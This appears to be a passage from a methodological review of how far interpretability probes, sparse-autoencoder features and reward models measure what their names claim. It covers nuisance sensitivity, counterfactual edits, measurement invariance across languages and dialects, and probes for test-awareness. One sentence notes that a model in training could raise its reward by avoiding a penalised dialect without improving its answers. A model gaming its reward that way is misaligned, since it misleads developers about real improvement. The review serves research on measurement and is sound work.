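A matrix with two methods can show that they disagree, but deciding which one is at fault takes other evidence. Martorell and Bianchi provide some for the probes. When they pushed a model's hidden states along a probe's direction, another language model classified the replies by which way they had pushed, with an accuracy between 0.63 and 0.97. Replies that a model wrote under an instruction to sound, for example, happy or focused also got higher probe scores. This supports the probes as measures of the emotion that a text expresses. It does not establish that they measure a state of the model, as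 the researchers acknowledge.

In larger models, the ratings of different concepts were less correlated with one another, but they were no more specific to their own probes.

Asking the question also shifted the probe scores, by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A neutral question about the length of the previous reply shifted them just as much. None of these models was a reward model, but the same problem could also affect reward-model studies that append a rubric question to a response before reading a probe, because the hidden state after the question may differ greatly from the one a reward head would score.

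### Cheap agreement

Using one language model for several jobs in a study can easily introduce method variance. Suppose the model tends to label hedged text as honest. A researcher trains a probe on the model's labels of honest and dishonest responses, so the probe learns to detect hedging. The researcher then shows the model passages that activate an SAE latent for hedging, and the model names the latent "honesty". To grade the name, the researcher has the same model predict, from the word "honesty" alone, which new passages will activate the latent. The model picks the hedged ones and scores well. The probe, the latent and the grade all agree because they share the model's error, and no step checked whether the statements were true.

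The labelling model's habits can account for much of the correlation between two measures. Suppose each measure is the sum of 0.5 times the concept, 0.6 times the habits, and independent error, where the concept and the habits are uncorrelated and the concept, the habits and each measure have variance 1. The two measures then correlate 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61, and more than half of this comes from the habits. Two measures built the same way for unrelated concepts would still correlate 0.36. Readers of a study that reports only the 0.61 cannot tell how much of it comes from the habits.

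Using several language models as judges is of limited help, because models that learned from similar text may share the same habits. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, warns that agreement among such judges is not agreement with human experts. As a partial precaution, no judge in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) rated a model from its own provider. The same study also counted words, disclaimers and refusals directly in the responses. These counts are crude, but they don't depend on any judge's taste. The equivalent for honesty would be checking a response's claims against known facts.

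ArmoRM would be an easy place to test for method variance, because its honesty head and one of its two helpfulness heads were trained on GPT-4's ratings, while the other helpfulness head was trained on human ratings. The test only requires scoring a few thousand responses and comparing two correlations. If the GPT-4 helpfulness head correlates more strongly with the honesty head than with the human helpfulness head, the scores depend more on who supplied the ratings than on the concept being rated. The opposite result would be weaker evidence, because all the heads use the same frozen hidden state and could share its biases regardless of who supplied the ratings.

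## Text-editing experiments: changing one attribute while holding the concept fixed

An experimenter can find out whether a feature tracks a response's helpfulness or its length by rewriting the response to change only one of them. The feature's correlation with human ratings may not show which one it tracks.

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, uses two made-up scores to explain why accuracy can't replace this test. Take restaurant reviews, and let T be 1 if the reviewer liked the service and 0 if not. Let N be the same for the food. T is the concept, N is the nuisance, and the two scores are

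s₁ = T and s₂ = T + αN, with α between 0 and 1

If α is 0.7, s₂ gives 1 or 1.7 to reviews that praise the service and 0 or 0.7 to reviews that criticise it. Every review that praises the service outscores every review that criticises it, so both scores classify the service perfectly. But changing only the food sentence from a complaint to praise leaves s₁ the same and raises s₂ by 0.7. A researcher who looks only at accuracy would miss this difference, even with more labelled reviews.

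### Klein's experiment

Klein looked for the same problem in real probes on two ordinary language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using four pairs of concept and nuisance. One pair was service and food in restaurant reviews, and another was occupation (surgeon or nurse) and gender in short biographies. The other two used negative sentiment in Amazon product reviews as the concept, with either negation (words such as "not" and "never") or the first person ("I", "my") as the nuisance.

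In the main training sets, concept and nuisance agreed in 90 per cent of texts. For each pair and model, Klein fitted 70 linear probes, using three fitting methods with various settings on seven layers. Klein then measured each probe's decodability as the probability that it scores a random text with the concept higher than a random text without it. A perfect probe gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5.

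Crowd workers had already edited the restaurant reviews for an earlier dataset. A language model edited the other texts, swapping names and pronouns in the biographies and making small changes to the Amazon reviews, such as "doesn't work" to "fails". Two judge models then compared each original with its edited version, without being told which was which or what was supposed to have changed. Klein kept an edit only if both judges accepted it.

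The nuisance sensitivity of a probe is

CF_N = (average change in score when an edit flips only N) / (average score gap between the two classes of T)

A positive CF_N means the score moved in the direction expected from the training correlation. CF_N is 0 for s₁ and α for s₂. When CF_N is 1, editing the nuisance moves the score as far as changing the concept would.

Any rewording might move a score a little, so Klein also made placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms and changed neither attribute. These edits typically moved scores by 0.01 to 0.06 of the class gap.

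The table covers the probes whose decodability was statistically equivalent to that of the best probe, within a margin of 0.01.

| Concept | Nuisance | Best decodability (Qwen) | CF_N, Qwen | CF_N, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service sentiment | Food sentiment | 0.966 | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.998 | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Negative sentiment | First person | 0.993 | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |
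| Negative sentiment | Negation | 0.992 | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |

For some of the best "service" probes on Qwen, rewriting the comments about the food moved the score more than four-fifths of the way to the other class. When Klein tested Qwen's near-best service probes only on reviews where food and service disagreed, their decodability fell from about 0.96 to between 0.44 and 0.69, and several were no better than guessing.

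Accuracy did not help identify probes with low nuisance sensitivity. Among reasonably accurate probes, the rank correlation between decodability and nuisance sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 depending on the setting. Testing whether a probe responds to its own concept didn't help either, because all the near-best service probes responded strongly to edits that changed the service, including those that also responded to edits that changed the food.

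Klein averaged hidden states over the whole text, whereas a reward head reads only the final token. A last-token check on Qwen gave similar results, with the near-best service probes ranging from 0.51 to 0.76. Klein did not test SAE features or reward models.

### Why accurate probes pick up a nuisance

On the Amazon reviews, the probes learned the correlation Klein put in the training data, not whatever naturally accompanies sentiment. Negation appears in 64 per cent of ordinary negative reviews and 30 per cent of positive ones, while the first person is about equally common in both. If the probes had absorbed that natural pattern, negation should have had the larger effect. But with equally strong correlations in the training sets, the first person had the larger effect, at a median of 0.12 to 0.17 against 0.05 to 0.06 for negation.

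Most of the directional effect disappeared when Klein trained probes on sets in which the concept and the nuisance were unrelated. For near-best probes, the effect stayed within 0.08 of zero on the biographies and both Amazon settings, but it still reached 0.28 for some of the Qwen probes on the restaurant reviews.

Klein attributes part of this remainder to the model representing food and service in similar directions, which can make a probe sensitive even when the data is perfectly balanced. The simplest probe takes the average hidden state of reviews with good service, subtracts the average for bad service, and uses the difference u as its weights. If a food edit moves the hidden state by v, the probe's nuisance sensitivity is (u·v)/(u·u), which equals the cosine between u and v when they have the same length. In the restaurant reviews, the cosine was between 0.65 and 0.83. Logistic regression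 can learn weights that avoid the overlap between these directions, and on these reviews it avoided much of it.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) had earlier raised a related doubt in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They worried that a probe might learn a task by itself, without much help from the model's representation. To test this, they built a control task that gave every word a random label, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising words. On hidden states from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2 per cent accuracy and scored 71.2 per cent on the control task. A small neural network scored 97.3 per cent on parts of speech and 92.8 per cent on the control task, so its high accuracy on parts of speech was much weaker evidence about what ELMo represents. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects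 that the control task looks little like natural language, because the best model for it only memorises.

A control task would not have caught Klein's sensitive probes, because they were linear and the information they used about the food was in the hidden states. The problem was that they used this information to score service.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, came closer to Klein's question by proving that a probe may use a nuisance feature even when the concept's own features already give 100 per cent accuracy. In an invented example, a hidden state has one entry for honesty and one for length. Two borderline responses are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the honest one is long. Two clear-cut responses are at (3, −1) and (−3, 1), so the honest one is short. A probe that uses only the honesty entry classifies all four correctly,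 and the nearest response is at distance 1 from the boundary. A probe that weights honesty and length equally also classifies all four correctly, but the nearest response is at distance 1.41. A method that maximises this distance will therefore choose the equal weights.

Logistic regression tends towards the maximum-margin solution if it trains for long enough on separable data. The Bradley-Terry loss is logistic regression on the differences h_chosen − h_rejected, so a reward head fitted on frozen layers could give weight to length because this widens the margin, even if length never helped it to predict a choice.

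### Choosing a less sensitive probe

Klein proposes choosing among accurate probes by measuring each one's accuracy on texts where concept and nuisance disagree, such as reviews that praise the service and complain about the food. This requires nuisance labels on a development set but no edits.

This test can mislead on its own, because a score that measured only dislike of the food would rank such reviews perfectly by service. In Klein's two-score example, s₂ also passes, because good service with bad food scores 1 and bad service with good food scores 0.7. The test is still useful in practice because real scores are noisy, and a gap of 0.3 produces more errors than a gap of 1.

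Klein also added 35 probes for the selection rule to choose from. Before fitting them, Klein estimated the directions along which the nuisance varied and removed those directions from the hidden states.

| Nuisance (Qwen) | CF_N, most accurate probe | CF_N, best on disagreeing texts | CF_N, same test with extra probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food sentiment | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Gender | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
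| First person | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Negation | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

With the extra probes available, the average loss in decodability was at most 0.007. That tradeoff is worthwhile, but the service probe's output still moved a third of the way between classes when only the food changed.

### Reasoning or a finished answer?

Researchers name SAE latents after training, so they often have to guess which nuisance attributes to test. Researchers studying "reasoning" features have repeatedly run into this problem.

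In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) started with answers that a language model wrote during reinforcement learning, each with a reward between −1 and 3. They labeled 1,000 answers with rewards of at least 2 "good reasoning" and 1,000 with rewards of at most 0.5 "bad reasoning". They trained an SAE on the hidden states that these answers produced in Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary language model.

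A silhouette score measures how cleanly points fall into groups, and a score near 1 means clean separation. The researchers got 0.79 using only the latents that distinguished the two classes, but 0.005 using all 16,384 latents. Since they had picked the latents for separating the classes, the higher score is little evidence of what those latents measure.

Their controls were more revealing:

- A classifier that saw only the words of the answers, with no hidden states, separated good from bad at 0.84 on the same scale as Klein's decodability (0.75 on a held-out set). Removing digits and formatting words hardly changed this.
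- A classifier that saw only three things, namely the answer's length, whether it had finished its reasoning section and whether it contained a boxed final answer, scored 0.70. Length alone scored 0.60.
- An SAE that other researchers had trained on general text did not separate the classes at all. None of its latents passed the selection threshold.

A boxed result appeared in 99 per cent of the good answers and 69 per cent of the bad ones. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the split mostly reflected whether the solution was complete. "Mostly" is a little strong, though completeness clearly matters. The 0.70 had a spread of 0.20 between test runs, and the word-based classifier did better even without the formatting words, so the answers also differed in other ways. The third control doesn't isolate the effect of the reward either, because the general SAE had never trained on answers of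 this kind. The right comparison would be an SAE trained on the same kind of answers without selecting them by reward, which the researchers leave to future work.

Editing the text would test the confound more directly. One could delete the boxed result from a correct solution, or add one to a muddled solution, and see which latents change. The example passages for the "Calculations and programming" latent from Zhang and colleagues' reward model tended to end in boxed answers, so the same edits would be worth trying on that latent.

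In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 22 combinations of language model, layer and dataset. For each combination, they took the 100 latents that best distinguished step-by-step reasoning from ordinary web text, then inserted a few of the words most associated with each latent into the web text. Inserting words such as "wait" or "therefore" does not turn a passage into reasoning, yet 45 to 90 per cent of the latents responded, depending on the combination.

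For 248 of the latents that did not respond, Ma and colleagues had a language model look for counterexamples, both text without reasoning that strongly activated the latent and paraphrases of real reasoning that barely activated it. They classified none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning feature. For example, one latent might respond to the phrase "Let's break down", and another to the formal tone of "We are given".

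This is a severe standard. The language model had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind, so the test shows that failures exist but doesn't measure how common they are. A feature that fails in a few contrived situations can still measure its concept, but these failures matter more if developers will use the feature in RLHF.

Ma and colleagues also explain why sparsity might favour cues. Suppose reasoning adds two things to a hidden state: a fixed cue of size 1 along one direction, and a varying part of about the same total size spread over 100 directions, or about 0.1 in each. An SAE that penalises total activation in effect subtracts a fixed amount from every activation and sets any negative result to zero. If that amount is 0.2, the cue survives at 0.8, while their theorem limits the varying part to about 5 per cent of its original squared size. The model is deliberately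 simple, but the same worry applies to rewards, because helpfulness takes many forms while a cue such as a bullet point varies little.

### Whether a feature responds to new examples

The opposite failure is a latent that responds only to its concept but misses many examples of it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) showed a language model 15 passages that activated a latent and asked it to write ten new passages of the same kind. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. The prompt included no description of the latent, so a bad description could not lower the measured sensitivity.

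Most latents responded to more than half of the new passages. In an SAE with about a million latents trained on Gemma 2 2B, another ordinary language model, 1,347 of the latents studied had labels that predicted their activations very well. Of these, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer. Human annotators checked 62 new passages that had failed to activate their latents. They rated 79 per cent of them indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 per cent of passages that had activated the latent, so flaws in the generated passages do not explain the failures.

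Average sensitivity fell from about 0.93 in SAEs with 65,000 latents to about 0.86 in those with a million. Both figures are probably too high, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare latents and latents that needed a longer context, which removed 79 per cent of latents in the largest SAEs. A "harmful request" latent that misses some harmful requests is an example of Messick's construct underrepresentation. A researcher who reads only the passages that activate the latent will not see the requests it misses.

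Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) combined correlation and editing in a study of images, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They trained SAEs on two vision models and matched latents to human labels such as "striped belly". They then used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird while keeping its pose and background, or to remove one object from a scene. If a latent represents the attribute, it should activate when an edit adds the attribute and stop activating when an edit removes it.

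Larger dictionaries often gave better matches to the labels but worse responses to the edits. The clearest case was a TopK SAE trained on bird images. Its matches kept improving up to 2,048 latents, while its response to edits peaked at a small dictionary size and then fell sharply. A larger dictionary gives a researcher more latents to choose from, and some will match a label because they respond to the background or another attribute that often appears with it.

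### When an edit changes too much

All of these experiments depend on the edits doing what the researcher intended. Klein's judges are a reasonable safeguard, although one of them was the model that had written most of the edits. To test the judges, Klein planted errors in edits they had already accepted. Texts with a reversed opinion, a changed occupation or garbled wording got past both judges at most 10 per cent of the time, but texts with changes to minor facts got past them 52 to 88 per cent of the time.

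Negation was particularly hard to edit cleanly. Replacing "not good" with "bad" removes the negation but also strengthens the complaint. Two other language models judged 12 to 22 per cent of a sample of accepted negation edits to be flawed. In another experiment, on toxic comments, Klein swapped the religious or sexual groups mentioned, and the judges rejected most of the swaps. For some pairs of concept and nuisance, a clean edit may not exist. For example, a comment about a baker who refused to serve a gay couple makes a different claim if the couple is straight.

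Rewriting has caused the same problem in work on actual reward models. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, a 2025 paper on training reward models with rewritten answers, calls perfect edits intractable and uses a language model to approximate them. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found a way to remove some of the error. To show the error, they added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change whether each review began with a vowel, which should not affect the reward. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. For one review, the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which made it look as though the reward model penalized opening vowels.

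They solve this by rewriting the text a second time, back to its original attribute, and comparing the two rewrites. The second rewrite of that review began with a vowel again, had no typos and scored −5.6, the same as the first, so the estimated effect of the vowel was zero. Across the whole set, the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the estimate from a single rewrite drifted away from zero.

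Reber and colleagues then applied the method to leading reward models. They estimated a much smaller effect of length than a simple comparison of long and short responses suggested, and they think much of the reported "length bias" may be an artifact of such comparisons. However, the method assumes that the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Typo correction satisfies this assumption, but changing length may not, because a model may add useful detail when it lengthens an answer and cut some when it shortens one, and these changes don't cancel.

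Even a perfect edit tests only a nuisance attribute that someone thought to change. For example, Klein's service probes could pass every test that edits what a review says about food and still respond to the reviewer's spelling.

### A length test for a helpfulness feature

The ArmoRM helpfulness head that learned from human ratings would be a suitable feature to test first. The test needs four answers to each prompt, one for each combination of two helpfulness levels and two lengths. It should use prompts for which people can check helpfulness without relying on taste, such as requests to fix a program or questions with known answers.

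For each prompt, the researcher starts with two short answers of equal length, one correct and one containing a serious mistake. A language model expands both to about twice as many words without adding information, then shortens them again. Following Reber and colleagues, the researcher compares the long versions with the re-shortened ones, so that the model has rewritten every text being compared. Same-length paraphrases serve as placebo edits.

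A program can check the lengths. To check the content, the researcher lists the facts or steps in each answer before any rewriting, and human readers mark which of them each version still has and note any useful additions. Planting an extra useful fact in a few long versions would show whether the readers catch such additions. Asking readers only which version is more helpful would be risky, because they may have the same preference for length that the test is meant to detect.

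Suppose the average scores come out as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with a serious mistake | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Correct answer | 2.0 | 2.2 |

Padding adds 0.4 to a wrong answer and 0.2 to a correct one, for an average of 0.3. Correctness adds 1.0 to an unpadded answer and 0.8 to a padded one, for an average of 0.9. The nuisance sensitivity is 0.3 / 0.9, or about 0.33. The same calculation would work on a plain reward model, since the prompt-only term c(x) cancels. If the effect of padding had a standard deviation of 0.5 across 400 prompts, the standard error of the 0.3 average would be 0.025.

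On these averages, every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, as with s₂, so a benchmark of ranked pairs would show no errors. But if each further doubling of length added 0.4, a wrong answer padded to about six times its original length would score the same as the short correct answer. It is therefore worth testing several lengths, including some longer than those usually found in the reward model's training data.

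The researcher should decide in advance how a valid feature would respond to the edit. For example, padding wastes the reader's time, so a valid helpfulness score should stay level or fall slightly as padding increases. For an SAE latent, the researcher should report both the share of answers that activate it and its average activation.

Running the four answers through ArmoRM's head both with and without Wang and colleagues' verbosity correction would take very little extra work and would show whether the correction works when only length changes. If the corrected score fell steeply as padding was added, the correction would have replaced a preference for long answers with a preference for short ones.

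## Comparisons across languages, groups and contexts

A length test in English would show how much ArmoRM's helpfulness head rewards padding in English answers, but not whether a score of 2 means the same amount of help in Hindi or in another dialect. Psychologists face this problem whenever they translate a questionnaire. If French and Japanese respondents get different anxiety scores, the two groups may differ in anxiety, or the translated questions may be easier to agree with in one of the languages.

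The property they want is measurement invariance, which the psychometrician William Meredith defined in 1993. Among people (or responses) with the same level of the concept, the group should make no difference to the distribution of scores:

P(score | concept level, group) = P(score | concept level)

Researchers usually test a linear version, which is the factor model with an intercept added. For a group g,

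score = τ_g + λ_g · ξ + ε

Here ξ is the level of the concept, τ_g is the score expected when ξ is zero, λ_g is the loading (how much one more unit of the concept raises the score), and ε is error. Psychologists then ask how much of this equation is the same in every group:

- configural invariance: the same factors affect the same scores
- metric invariance: the loadings are equal too
- scalar invariance: the intercepts are also equal
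- strict invariance: so are the error variances

With metric invariance, a researcher can compare improvements across two languages, because one extra unit of helpfulness adds the same number of points in both. Comparing average scores requires scalar invariance. Error variances matter when someone applies a cut-off. If the errors are normally distributed, an answer with an expected score one point below the cut-off passes about 2 per cent of the time when the errors' standard deviation is 0.5, and about 16 per cent when it is 1.

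Exam designers test the same property one question at a time. A question shows differential item functioning if people of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly depending on their group. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, applied this idea to translated benchmarks, with about 100 ordinary language models taking the place of pupils. Their models include

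P(correct) = sigmoid(a(θ − b))

where θ is ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination. Since a(θ − b) = −ab + aθ, discrimination acts as a loading and −ab as an intercept.

Dhar and colleagues put two languages on one scale by using the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages as anchors. Of the remaining maths questions, an average of 48 per cent became significantly easier or harder relative to English. On a general knowledge benchmark, the figure was 32 per cent. Discrimination was even less stable than difficulty, so they could not find anchors for testing it.

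If translation made every question harder by the same amount, anchors would not reveal it, and the effect would look like lower ability in that language. The problem is worse for a reward model with a single score, because it has no second score to serve as an anchor.

### What cancels and what does not

Suppose a reward model scores English text as 1.0 × accuracy + 0.5 × courtesy. Response A has accuracy 2 and courtesy 0, and response B has accuracy 1 and courtesy 1. The table shows what happens when one part of the formula changes.

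| Situation | Score of A | Score of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prompt and responses | 2.0 | 1.5 | A |
| Hindi, intercept 2 points higher | 4.0 | 3.5 | A |
| Hindi, loading on accuracy 0.4 instead of 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | B |
| English prompt, A in a dialect with an intercept 0.8 lower | 1.2 | 1.5 | B |

A higher intercept for Hindi prompts does not affect which of two responses to the same prompt the model prefers. It is an example of the shift c(x), which preference data do not determine. It does matter if a developer filters out every response that scores below 3, because both English responses fail and both Hindi responses pass.

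The lower loading on accuracy reverses the ranking because courtesy now counts for relatively more. If both loadings fell to 40 per cent of their English values, A would still score higher, by 0.8 to 0.6. But this equal reduction could still harm Hindi speakers. In RLHF, multiplying r by 0.4 has the same effect as making the penalty for moving away from the original language model 2.5 times as strong, so training would improve Hindi answers less than English ones.

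In the last row, the intercept depends on the response, not the prompt, so it doesn't cancel, and A scores lower despite being the better answer by the model's own weights. A language model in training could also raise its reward by avoiding the penalized dialect without improving its answers.

### Reward models in 23 languages

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an invariance test on actual reward models. The study tested four reward models, two of them from the Skywork-Reward family, on the same prompts and responses in 23 languages. Average scores differed significantly between languages for every model. Languages with less text on the web tended to get higher scores, with a rank correlation of −0.81 between a language's share of web pages and its average reward.

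Ranking tests can hide differences in score levels between languages. On safety prompts, the 8B Skywork model ranked 93 per cent of English pairs and 87 per cent of Ukrainian pairs correctly. But when Zhou and colleagues applied the same cut-off score to all languages, 23 per cent of English responses passed, compared with 67 per cent of Ukrainian responses.

They describe the differences as language-specific baselines, which would be intercepts. But they scored only the rejected response from each pair, and with those alone a weaker loading can look like a higher intercept. Suppose good and bad responses have quality levels of 2 and −2, the loading is 1.0 in English and 0.5 in Greek, and both intercepts are zero. The bad response scores −2 in English and −1 in Greek, so Greek seems to be scored more generously. But the good response would score 2 in English and only 1 in Greek.

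Some of their other results suggest that loadings do differ. The same Skywork model ranked 99 per cent of English chat pairs correctly, but only 83 per cent of Hindi and 74 per cent of Hebrew pairs. Hindi and Hebrew were also among the most generously scored languages. A model that processes Hebrew less well may fail to detect flaws and so penalize them less. Translation errors could also lower the accuracy. Zhou and colleagues describe the translations as professional and human-checked, while another study of reward models describes the same benchmark as machine-translated.

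Zhou and colleagues suspect that uncertainty inflates scores. Rewards were higher in languages where the underlying model assigned the responses lower probability, but language still predicted the score after they controlled for that probability. Within a single language, less probable chat responses tended to score lower.

Subtracting a separate constant for each language reduced the gap in pass rates by 61 per cent on average. Because a constant shifts all of a language's scores equally, it could not correct differences in how widely scores spread. Nor could it correct for particular items scoring unusually high or low in particular languages, which accounted for about 19 per cent of the variance. Separate cut-offs also require software to identify the language of each prompt. When the researchers put an English wrapper around Hindi content, a standard tool labelled 44 per cent of the prompts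 as English. Under the English cut-off, 75 per cent of these prompts passed instead of the intended 50 per cent.

### Dialect and culture

Dialect makes it easier to separate the prompt's effect on the reward from the response's. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) changed only the prompt. Ten reward models scored the same correct answer twice, once with the question in standard American English and once with it in African American English. Eight models had a significant average gap between the two scores, but its direction depended on the task. Scores were 0.43 points higher with the standard version for questions about algorithms, and 0.14 points higher with the African American English version for planning questions.

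Yang calls these gaps unstable dialect preferences, but they might not be preferences. The answer stayed the same while the prompt changed, so the gaps could come entirely from c(x), which never affects a choice between two answers to the same prompt. Scoring a good and a bad answer after each version of the question would show whether the gaps come only from c(x).

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used hand-written rules to translate both the prompts and the responses of a standard benchmark into African American English, then tested 17 reward models. Accuracy fell in all 17, by 4 percentage points on average, and the fall was significant in 12. A fixed penalty on the dialect can't explain this, because it would lower the scores of both responses in a pair equally. Either the models became worse at telling good responses from bad ones, or the translation damaged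 some of the responses.

Some of the apparent penalty on dialect may be a penalty on awkward writing. All 17 models gave higher scores to the mainstream versions of the benchmark responses, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. On pairs written by people, mostly tweets and their mainstream rewrites, six models scored the mainstream version higher and eleven scored the dialect version higher, some only slightly. Speakers of the dialect had rated text from one set of the translation rules as faithful in meaning but only moderately natural (3.0 out of 5).

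Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) went beyond translation in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, using a benchmark of 8,576 questions about ten cultures. For 300 of the answers, they changed the cultural content or made surface edits, such as rephrasing, removing the culture's name or switching the response's language. Only the best of five reward models that output a single score responded more to the changes in cultural content than to the surface edits.

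They also kept the prompt fixed and translated the response into ten languages, which isolates the kind of intercept that does not cancel. Consistency varied widely between models, and some favoured English. Their consistency measure, e^(−k|Δ|), falls as the score difference Δ grows, at a rate set by k. Unless the models' scores share a scale, a reward model with a narrow range of scores will look consistent whatever it measures.

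Multilingual benchmarks now cover images too. *Lost in Translation* (2026) extends a test for reward models that judge text about pictures to 25 languages.

### Why average scores are not enough

A difference between two groups' average scores has two possible sources. If the loadings are equal and μ is each group's average level of the concept,

mean_A − mean_B = (τ_A − τ_B) + λ(μ_A − μ_B)

Only the first term is a failure of invariance, since a good measure should pick up the second. A researcher can separate the two by matching the responses on the concept, so that μ_A = μ_B, or by measuring the concept another way.

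Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, relied on an assumption instead. They treated academic fields as social groups and had eight reward models, including ArmoRM, score 2,000 paper abstracts from each of eight fields. The prompt asked for an abstract to fit the paper's title. Depending on the model, between 23 and 26 of the 28 pairs of fields received significantly different scores.

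With 2,000 abstracts per field, a gap of about a tenth of a standard deviation is enough for significance, so the counts are a poor guide to how large the gaps are. The published test statistics imply that field accounted for about 3 per cent of the variance in ArmoRM's scores and up to 18 per cent in another model's. These differences are real. Song, Yao and colleagues call them unfair because experts wrote all the abstracts, but experts in one field may write clearer abstracts than experts in another. The prompts also differed between fields, so c(x) alone could have produced gaps.

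They also conclude that the best reward models are the fairest. Their measure of fairness divides the largest gap by the model's average score. Adding ten points to every score from a model trained only on comparisons would therefore make it look fairer without changing any of its judgements. Nemotron, the top-ranked model, did well on this measure but had the second-strongest group differences in the ordinary statistical test.

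Equal averages don't prove invariance either. *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems*, a 2026 survey about AI agents in online dating, found almost no difference between its English-language respondents and the rest. But two of the seven questions worked differently in English. Once the model allowed for this, the English group was more willing to deal with other people's agents. The difference in how the questions worked had offset this difference in willingness.

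Training on absolute feedback instead of comparisons can make scores more comparable across prompts. *WildReward* (2026) does this with signals from real conversations and tests how often a good answer to one prompt outscores a bad answer to another, which ordinary ranking benchmarks don't measure.

### When the prompt determines the probe

A feature's meaning might change between languages, social groups and other contexts, such as differently worded prompts. The wording of a prompt can also alter the feature itself.

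Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied probes meant to detect whether an ordinary language model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers build such a probe by averaging the hidden states for prompts that announce a test and subtracting the average for prompts that look like everyday use. They then report how well the resulting direction separates new examples, and treat the result as a property of the model. Noël wrote six ways to announce a test and six ways to suggest everyday use, and used all 36 pairings with the same tasks.

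Two directions built from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions built from different wordings had an average similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. If hidden states varied equally in every direction, scores from two probes using directions that far apart would correlate at only 0.37, even though the probes would have the same name.

The conclusion also depended on the wording. Across four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, larger models appeared more aware of being tested under 21 wordings and less aware under 15, with correlations from −0.99 to 0.94. Two published studies had disagreed about this, and both of their results fall within that range.

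Noël used generalizability theory, which Cronbach and others developed to divide the variance in a score among its sources. With V for a variance, k for the number of wordings and n for the number of item sets, the reliability of a comparison between models is

V_model / (V_model + V_model×wording / k + V_model×item / n + V_rest / (k·n))

Differences between models accounted for 0.8 per cent of the total variance. The largest obstacle to reliability was the model×wording term, which is large when different wordings rank the models differently. Reliability with one wording was 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.54. These figures come from only four models. Reliability varied on two other model families but never exceeded 0.27.

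A reward head's direction is fixed once training ends, but the direction found by probing a reward model can depend on the wording of the prompts used to find it. Someone who finds an "honesty" direction by contrasting "answer truthfully" with "answer deceptively" has used one of many possible wordings, and should repeat the procedure with several others before naming the result.

A probe with a fixed direction can still misclassify requests when its cut-off was chosen on a different dataset. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests kept similar ranking accuracy on later versions of a language model, but that a cut-off chosen on one dataset did not work on another. On a new set of prompts, the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

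### The dispute over strict invariance

Real questionnaires often fail the stricter tests, and researchers disagree about what a failure means. In 2021 the political scientist Christian Welzel and colleagues argued that the problem is overstated. They say that concepts pass invariance tests more easily when groups hardly differ on them. If nearly everyone in a very tolerant country gives the highest answer to every question about tolerance, the answers barely vary, so they correlate weakly, the loadings look low and the test fails. Welzel and colleagues would instead check whether national averages relate as expected to other national characteristics, much as Cronbach and Meehl recommended with their nomological network.

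Meuleman and colleagues replied that this check is circular, because the correlation between national averages and an outcome such as democracy is informative only if the averages are comparable. Sokolov had earlier found that Welzel's own index of values lacks invariance across countries.

Zhou found that reward models gave higher scores to languages with less text on the web. Validating average rewards by correlating them with another characteristic of the same languages could therefore mislead. Any characteristic related to the amount of web text could correlate with the rewards, even if the answers were equally helpful in all 23 languages.

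Welzel's explanation for low loadings also applies less well to reward models. It depends on people reaching the end of a scale, and a reward model's score usually has no upper limit. Without a ceiling, a narrow range of helpfulness lowers correlations but leaves the loading in the linear equation unchanged. The explanation could still apply to the ratings that trained the model, since a scale from 0 to 4 has a ceiling.

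A score that fails an invariance test can still be useful. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained language models with 17 reward models. A reward model's accuracy on their cultural benchmark explained over 60 per cent of the variation in how well the trained models handled cultural questions, while accuracy on a translated general benchmark explained less than 10 per cent. The cultural benchmark is useful for choosing a reward model even though nobody has shown that its scores mean the same thing in Thai and in Spanish.

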